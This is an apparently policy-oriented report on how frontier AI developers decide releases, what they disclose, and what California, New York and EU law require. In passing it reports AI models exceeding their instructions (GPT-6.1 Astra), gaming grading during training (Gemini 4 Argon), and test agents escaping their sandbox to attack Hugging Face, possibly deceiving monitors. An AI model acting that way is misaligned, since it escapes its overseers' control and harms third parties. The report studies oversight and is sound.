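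OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but not because of a capability threshold. It did not say that the model had become too good at hacking or biology, and it had already released a model rated Critical that month. Mowshowitz recounts that Altman said on CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

However, there may be an indirect connection. OpenAI had argued that a model with Astra's cyber capabilities needs a very high standard of alignment, because it could do serious damage even without a malicious user. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as capable as its predecessor, which seems likely, a tendency to exceed its instructions was more dangerous than it would have been in a weaker model that could not break into hardened systems. OpenAI did not give this as its reason, but it follows from the company's own account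 of why Astra was safe enough to release.

The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a product with a planned launch date. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was following a firm rule, because none of these reports gives a score for either fault or states the standard the model missed. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for future versions of GPT-6, so it lost some time and one release, but not its whole investment.

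In October 2026, Google also reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Gemini 4 Argon had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but had in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. Like the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, these findings concern what a model tends to do, which a threshold based on what it can do may miss.

### How often did a threshold change a release?

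The table covers the main cases but excludes limits that governments requested or ordered. It includes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released on 22 September.

| Model | Threshold finding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Weapons threshold not ruled out | General release with new safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | Release to paying customers with new safeguards |
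| GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity | Release to paying customers, with API access later |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No formal cyber threshold | Access for selected organisations only |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reached Critical in cybersecurity | Delay, then general release with advanced cyber uses restricted |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Treated as High in cybersecurity and biology | General release with existing safeguards |
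| GPT-6.1 Astra | None given as a reason | Withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Reached Critical in cybersecurity | General release with advanced cyber uses restricted |

None of these thresholds stopped a release outright. GPT-6 Astra is the only clear case in which a threshold helped delay a whole model. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the delay affected only one way of using the model. In the other cases with a threshold finding, the developer released the model with new or existing safeguards. Most of the OpenAI models released between February and August 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, would also fall into this last group if they were included.

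Adding safeguards can also narrow a release. A filter that stops most customers from writing exploits is a safeguard, but it also makes the product less capable for them. By that standard, thresholds have narrowed nearly every release in the table, usually by restricting a small number of dangerous uses that few customers would miss.

Finding that a model has reached a threshold tends to have less effect when the company has dealt with that threshold before. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI used the safeguards it had built for their GPT-5.6 predecessors. It did not run separate tests for Critical capability in biology on Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High capability. This approach leaves more effort for more dangerous models and is reasonable as long as the older safeguards still work.

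The small number of delays could mean that the thresholds are working. They are supposed to give developers time to prepare, and a company that starts early enough can release a dangerous model safely and on schedule. The small number could also mean that companies treat whatever safeguards they can finish by the launch date as "sufficient". The published cases fit both explanations, because outsiders see a model only after its developer decides to release it or announces that it won't. They rarely hear about a launch that slipped by a month before the company announced a date, or about a model that a company quietly dropped.

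The two strictest decisions in the table were to keep Mythos Preview from the public and to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases, the developer went further than its published capability thresholds appear to have required.

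## What do developers publish, and what do they withhold?

Outsiders know about the releases and delays of 2025 and 2026 largely because developers chose to describe them. A developer can disclose only that it reviews its models, or go as far as listing the reviews it failed to carry out. The table divides this range into six levels.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider still cannot tell |
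|---|---|
| 1. That a review exists | What level of ability sets one off |
| 2. The text of the threshold | Whether a particular model reached it |
| 3. The test results | Why the developer thought they justified its decision |
| 4. The reasoning from results to decision | Who decided, and whether anyone objected |
| 5. The decision record, with any dissent | Whether other models failed a review or skipped it |
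| 6. Failed and skipped reviews | Whether the list is complete |

In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed little about their joint board beyond its existence. If a former employee claimed that a model should have gone to the board, either company could reply that the model was below the unpublished threshold, and outsiders could not check. For the same reason, a company that had kept its promise could not prove it.

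Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished review took place. The public learned that GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board only when Murati testified about it more than two years later.

A published threshold gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. AISI, for example, could compare its own results with OpenAI's definition of Critical. But the wording may leave a lot of room for interpretation. According to METR, Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so an outsider would need to know which other tools Meta had in mind to apply them. xAI's framework outlines thresholds that the company "may utilize", which hardly commits it to using them. OpenAI's wording is firmer, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not detail the company's capability tests.

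Published test results let outsiders dispute a finding. The Astra system card, for example, shows that Astra's score on one biology test is above or below the trigger depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. Outsiders still cannot see tests that a developer ran and left out. Results are also less informative without a threshold to compare them with. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists scores from a cybersecurity test for which Anthropic had no formal threshold.

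The reasoning shows how a developer got from the scores to a decision. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI must document its justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Those conditions would be especially useful to outsiders, who could watch for them after release, but this rule doesn't require OpenAI to publish the justification.

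A decision record would add who took part, who objected and what they asked for. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a concern about a model passes through thresholds, tests, safeguards, internal review and "selective disclosure" before it appears in a public document. Disagreement can easily disappear along the way. An OpenAI system card could read the same whether the company's advisers approved the model unanimously or by one vote.

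Without a record of failed and skipped reviews, ten published reviews might be all the reviews a company owed, or ten out of fifteen.

### How the developers compare

All six developers in the next table publish the text of their thresholds, a clear improvement on the joint board's practice in 2023. They differ much more in what they publish about individual models. The entries for Google's safeguards and for Meta are based on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which examined what companies had disclosed about their main models. A dash means the documents named in the row report no such case.

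| | Threshold text | Test results | Reasoning | Failed or skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint board, 2023 | None in the two companies' October answers | None that the answers link to the board | None in the answers | – |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | GPT-6 Astra system card | Summarised in the same card | Gaps in monitoring, in its August 2026 post on pacing development |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Claude Opus 4 system card | Risk Reports required by its policy | Late round of tests, in its own account of the policy |
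| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Safety post on Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 2.5 safeguards listed but not matched to risks, according to Wan and colleagues | – |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Summaries for companies that build on its models, under the same framework | Written for its executives, under the same framework | India test, confirmed to The New York Times after a denial |
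| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, quoted by METR | None published with Llama 4, according to Wan and colleagues | No account of Llama 4's safeguards, according to Wan and colleagues | – |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, quoted by METR | Biology and chemistry scores, listed by Future of Life Institute | No rating under its framework, according to Future of Life Institute | – |

The table has no column for decision records because none of these documents includes a vote or a dissenting opinion. The entries based on 2025 evidence may be out of date. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety more broadly, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

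OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the most about individual models. In its August post, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not previously covered all training runs and other tasks in which a model used tools. OpenAI also keeps a dated list of changes to the Astra system card. The list shows that within three weeks of release, OpenAI had corrected scores from a wrongly configured health test, added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and removed a chart that it thought might confuse people. Readers who want to check the chart need an earlier copy of the card.

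Anthropic published a system card and a separate risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, wrote on its blog that it had not seen another developer publish a detailed card for a model it chose not to release. WaveSpeed also noted that the documents did not include the model's formal safety tier.

Developers probably disclose their failures less completely than anything else. Hugging Face already knew that OpenAI's models had broken into its systems, and Microsoft confirmed the India test only after a former OpenAI employee described it to a reporter. Companies have much less reason to disclose a failure that nobody else has noticed.

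### Late and missing system cards

Developers have sometimes released a model before publishing its safety report, or without publishing one. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described system cards as a regular practice for new frontier systems. It also promised a card for the company's deep research tool before access was expanded, so the tool's first users had it before the card was published.

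#### Three cases in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a safety report, which critics said broke promises it had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google explained that the release was experimental. It published a short report in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

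People outside Google could already use the model, so this was a first release, though "experimental" may describe how finished the product was. If a developer can postpone its report by choosing a different label, the public may get the report only after a warning would have been most useful. Google may have finished its tests before the launch and written them up later, so the delay does not show that it skipped them.

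OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, having decided for itself that its reporting promise did not cover the model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. This is reasonable if OpenAI already offered more capable models and had reported on them. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than some existing models, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison showing that it was less dangerous in every area that mattered.

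xAI's Grok 4 was a clearer gap because xAI presented it as its latest frontier model. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that the company released it in July without a system card and said it had tested the model internally, but gave no details. By November, Future of Life Institute's comparison included results that xAI had published from biology and chemistry tests. These were useful, but they came too late for anyone deciding whether to trust Grok 4 at launch.

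#### GPT-5.4 Pro and other gaps in 2026

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 Pro had no system card. A forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and organising cyberattacks. According to a later correction to the post, Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro, released in June 2025.

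OpenAI said it did not publish a system card for o3-pro because it used the same underlying model as o3, which already had one. But a Pro version usually spends more computation on each answer, which can let the same model solve harder problems. The ordinary version's card is therefore good evidence about the model's knowledge and training, but weaker evidence about the most it can do.

The post's title goes further than its evidence. The post says that, to the best of its authors' knowledge, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without safety tests, but the missing card does not prove it. OpenAI may have tested Pro without reporting it, or run the tests for the Thinking card at settings close to Pro's. A sentence in the Thinking card saying which was true would have settled most of the argument.

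By late 2026, OpenAI was publishing addenda for many smaller changes. Its *Deployment safety* page, which lists its cards, includes an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A short addendum is sensible for variants because it can refer to the original tests and report only what has changed.

A developer can also publish a system card on time but disclose less in it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data and had added a safeguard that makes the models perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. According to the analysis, both choices appear to be specific to Anthropic. It also argues that the card understates the seriousness of some steps backwards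 on safety, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable ones.

Disclosing exactly when the hidden safeguard operates could help someone get around it, but an outside tester who does not know about it could mistake a restricted model for an incapable one. Anthropic could disclose that the safeguard exists and which broad subjects it affects without explaining how it detects dangerous requests.

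### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures such gaps across the industry. Researchers from Stanford and other universities use 100 yes-or-no questions to check what each company discloses about its main model. The third edition, from December 2025, was still the latest in October 2026, when the Brazilian news outlet Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

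For that edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and discussed their disagreements. The companies could then dispute their scores or provide more information, and scores rose by almost ten points on average during this stage. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into responding.

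Five of the questions concern risks:

- Does the company list the risks it considered?
- Does it publish the results of its own risk tests when it releases the model?
- Does it publish what others would need to repeat those tests?
- Does it name the outside groups that tested the model before release?
- Does it name the parties it hired to assess the risks?

Five more questions concern safeguards, including whether the company matches them to particular risks and publishes evidence that they work. Each "yes" counts for 20% of the score in the table.

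| Company and model | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 60% | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 20% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 20% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 32% | 37% |

Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results when they released their models. Only three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and none published what an outsider would need to repeat those safeguard tests. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed thresholds for withholding a model or examining it further. Microsoft declined to take part, so it has no score.

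IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, the highest total in the Index's history. This makes it the most open company, but not necessarily the one with the safest models. A company can get credit for publishing a poor test result, so the Index is more useful for finding missing information than for judging whether a release was wise.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had changed most of the questions. Of the 100 questions in the new edition, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish, so some of the decline was real. The stricter questions make it unclear how much.

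### Reasons for withholding information

Microsoft argued in its 2023 answer that different audiences need different information. Someone using Bing Chat, for example, needs to know different things from a company building its own product on GPT-4. By the same principle, a developer can compromise between full publication and secrecy by redacting a report, publishing it later, or showing it in confidence to a regulator. How well each option works depends on the reason for secrecy.

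#### Helping attackers

A full record of Astra's safety tests could include details that would clearly be dangerous to publish, such as the jailbreaks that worked, the exploits Astra wrote and any useful advice it gave about pathogens. The text of a threshold and the number of advisers who objected to a release are of very little use to an attacker.

Redacting sensitive details solves much of the security problem with publishing. OpenAI, for example, published Astra's success rates against real software without publishing working exploits. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index described how they protect their models' weights. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think developers can describe these protections in general terms with little or no loss of security.

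Delaying publication works well for a software flaw, because a developer can release the details after most users have installed a fix, but instructions for making a pathogen may be just as dangerous in ten years. A regulator with confidential access could check the redacted parts in both cases, though it would then have to protect a valuable collection of secrets.

#### Spoiling the tests

Test questions that a developer publishes may end up in the training data of later models and contaminate their results. This is a reasonable concern, but keeping the questions secret also makes contamination harder to detect. No company in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

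A developer can publish its method, a few sample questions and the scores, and keep the remaining questions private. Delayed publication is especially suitable here because the developer can release the full test after retiring it. Until then, a body such as AISI could run the private questions and confirm the results. The risk of contamination does not justify withholding the scores or the level that would have triggered a review.

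#### Inviting lawsuits

Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a model's risks could make its developer easier to sue. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gives liability as one reason developers became more secretive about their data. The same concern applies to reviews. If an adviser writes that a safeguard is inadequate and the model later contributes to a disaster, a victim's lawyer will want to use that memo as evidence. Advisers who expect this may object only in conversation, or not at all.

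A document that a company keeps private can still be used in court. Sutskever's memo about the joint board became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, although OpenAI had never published it. A company can avoid that risk only by not writing down its concerns, which would also leave its directors less informed.

A redacted record could give the number of objections and the main reasons for them without naming anyone. Publication could also be delayed, as at the US Federal Reserve, which publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. Five years is a long time in AI, but knowing that the record will come out could discourage a company from misdescribing a decision now. Giving a regulator confidential access would do less to make staff candid. The regulator might use the record to punish the company, so staff could remain guarded unless the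 law limited how the regulator used it.

#### Revealing trade secrets

Test reports can reveal how a developer trains a model, how it gets the best performance out of it and what an unreleased product can do. Developers have much less commercial reason to keep a model's scores secret once it is on sale, because competitors can then test it themselves. Publishing the full report on the day of release would therefore avoid most of the commercial harm from disclosure.

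In the Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 companies published capability results when they released their models, three times as many as published risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores attract customers, while risk results may lead to lawsuits. Trade secrecy alone cannot easily explain the difference, since competitors can also learn how good a product is from its capability scores.

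Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, argued in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that asking developers precise questions largely avoids the conflict between openness and competition. A developer can state its threshold and test score, for example, without explaining how it trained the model. A few facts, such as a new technique for drawing out a model's abilities, would remain sensitive. A regulator could examine those in confidence, but the developer would still need to trust the regulator's staff, some of whom might later work for a competitor.

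#### Proving that a review took place

A company with good reasons to keep a whole review secret could still prove that it had written one. It could run the finished report through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file into a short string of characters, and publish the string on the day of the decision. Changing a single word in the report would produce a different string, and it is practically impossible to construct another report that produces the same string. A court or regulator that later obtained the report could repeat the calculation to confirm that the company had not written or altered the report after publishing the string.

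The string would reveal nothing useful about the file's contents, provided the company added random text to the file so that nobody could guess its wording and check the guess. It would distinguish a secret review from one invented after an accident, but it would not show that the review was any good.

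## What does the law require?

Two sets of rules for frontier models are in force as of December 2026: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three, developers write their own capability thresholds and don't need government approval to release a model. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but in June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models.

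| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the Commission designates |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Any company that places such a model on the EU market |
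| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, in measurable terms if it follows the Code of Practice |
| Published at release | Summary of risk assessments and results | Much as in California | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Sent only to a regulator | Incident reports and summaries on internal use | Much as in California | Full framework, full model report and incident reports |
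| Outside reviewer | Optional | Optional | Expected under the Code, with exceptions |
| Power to stop a release | None in the Act | None in the Act | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose such a risk.

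A developer can meet that requirement without giving any numbers. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" would probably be enough, since the section requires a description of the developer's approach and sets no standard of precision. The developer must also describe how it reviews test results and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but it decides what counts as adequate.

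Once the developer has published the framework, however, its voluntary commitments become legally binding, and it can be fined for breaking them.

A developer can also change those rules. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and the section does not require it to publish before the change takes effect. A company could therefore relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. The report it must publish at release might reveal the change sooner, and the company could not lawfully mislead anyone about its compliance in the meantime.

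#### At release

The release report is due by the time the developer deploys a new model. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the developer took to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Google's three-week delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be a violation if the model were large enough to fall under the law, and calling the release experimental would be a poor defence.

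An earlier draft of the bill, amended by a California Assembly committee in 2025, would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and to document their response. The final text requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. Most developers would mention a crossed threshold in such a summary, but a developer could report a score without explaining what it meant under its own framework.

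The law applies again when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, and each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The status of variants such as GPT-5.4 Pro is therefore uncertain. OpenAI released Pro without a separate system card after SB 53 took effect, but it could argue that Pro was not a substantial modification of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so that model's card was enough.

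#### Internal use, incidents and redactions

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public does not receive these summaries.

Developers also have 15 days to tell the office about a critical safety incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report the July attack on Hugging Face, because the law covers incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

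The exclusion may be narrower than that. Under the law, an incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception is excluded only if it happens during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. If the agents also deceived OpenAI's monitors, a lawyer could argue that the company had to report it, though the increase in risk would be hard to prove.

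A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the published one.

In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature gave transparency as its aim and accepted that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

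### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law close to California's.

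Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the act now defines large developers by their revenue instead of the computation they use. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* puts the threshold at $500 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a developer based elsewhere cannot easily avoid it.

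New York will require large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the attorney general will enforce some of it, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

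The department can also write rules, and may use them to require more detail about thresholds than California does. But the final law omits the strongest provision of the bill legislators passed in June 2025, which would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, so its rules cover more models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

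Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They choose the tiers themselves but must send the full framework containing these choices to the Commission's AI Office. The office should also receive a report on each model by the time the model goes on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report.

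This report has to contain much of what developers leave out of system cards. The company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and what would make that reasoning fail. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether anyone outside the company had a say. The public gets much less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information.

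The Code is also the only one of these texts that requires outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they cannot find suitable evaluators despite searching early. The evaluators supply evidence but have no veto.

The Act's treatment of internal use is less clear. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover a model that a company never intends to sell. Signatories to the Code, however, commit to assessing risks throughout development. For models on the market, they update their reports when the original reasoning no longer holds, and check the most capable models at least every six months.

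The Commission has stronger powers than either state. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But developers do not need its permission to launch a model. Its fines can also be much larger. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026.

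### What a joint board would have to disclose

GPT-4 is the only model that Microsoft and OpenAI named as having gone to their joint Deployment Safety Board. The California and New York laws would probably not cover it. Outside estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but a fifth of the two states' threshold. The table assumes that OpenAI releases a larger model in all three places and that the joint board still reviews it.

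| | California and, from 2027, New York | European Union, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| The board's thresholds | Public description, if OpenAI uses them to identify catastrophic risk | Full text to the AI Office if they are part of OpenAI's framework, and possibly a public summary |
| A completed review | Public summary, if the review is part of OpenAI's framework | Account of the decision to the AI Office |
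| A skipped review | No duty to announce it, but a violation if the framework required the review | No separate duty to announce it, but the account of the decision should not conceal it |

The condition in the California column matters because neither company's current framework mentions the board, so skipping a joint review would not break any rule that SB 53 requires them to follow. OpenAI could also keep the board's thresholds private if those thresholds measured general ability and the company used different ones for catastrophic risk. In Europe, it would be harder to leave the board out entirely, because Microsoft's approval would be outside input into OpenAI's decision.

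SB 53 requires the company that trained a model to publish a release report. If the Bing test in India were repeated with a model OpenAI had supplied for use in Bing, OpenAI would have to publish the report by the time it supplied the model. But giving a model to another company mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. If Microsoft received a model on those terms and then released it to customers without telling OpenAI, it is unclear which company, if either, would have broken the law. The EU rules would not apply to a test confined to India unless the model was also on the EU market.

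SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk from retaliation if they tell the attorney general about a violation, which makes it safer for them to report a skipped review.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect, when a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and its framework called for safeguards at that level against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

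OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. Its tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the framework was ambiguous.

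OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution, but assumed that the model's autonomy was below the relevant level. A company can have good reasons for treating the two differently, but the assumption about autonomy meant that OpenAI did not have to apply a set of safeguards.

The wording of SB 53 may also help OpenAI less than it seems to. The law excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable, but it has no equivalent exception to the separate duty to comply with the framework. If a court read the framework as The Midas Project does, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading might not be a complete defence.

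California's attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. No finding for or against OpenAI has become public. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and requires it only to be honest and follow that plan.

### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

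The state has acted more forcefully over the Hugging Face attack, using older laws. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September.

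California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models securely. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide full details.

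These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how they portray it. A spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and would continue to work with the attorney general.

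Bonta's choice of laws makes sense because a judge who finds a public nuisance can order a company to change how it works, whereas SB 53 provides for fines of at most $1 million per violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging. The attack happened during testing, where SB 53 requires little beyond what the developer has put in its own framework.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted the injunction, OpenAI would have to accept an outside reviewer, which neither state's AI law requires.

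### The US federal government as a reviewer

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that created a federal capability threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on classified tests, which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models".

The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to such models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order expressly does not authorise a licence requirement for new models.

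#### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released only days before. *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

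The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. It sent its demand in an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter on 26 June made an exception for certain trusted partners. Fable returned to general use on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions.

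The government may have had good evidence of danger, but outsiders cannot check it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the ban. He argued that models of this class were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. If he was right, blocking them protected the public less, because attackers could get similar help elsewhere. But he agreed that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws and did especially well at writing exploits.

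#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch about 12 days later. OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

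The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused the request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank criticizes the administration, but its reasoning is plausible because the request came two weeks after the Commerce Department showed it could shut a model down. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

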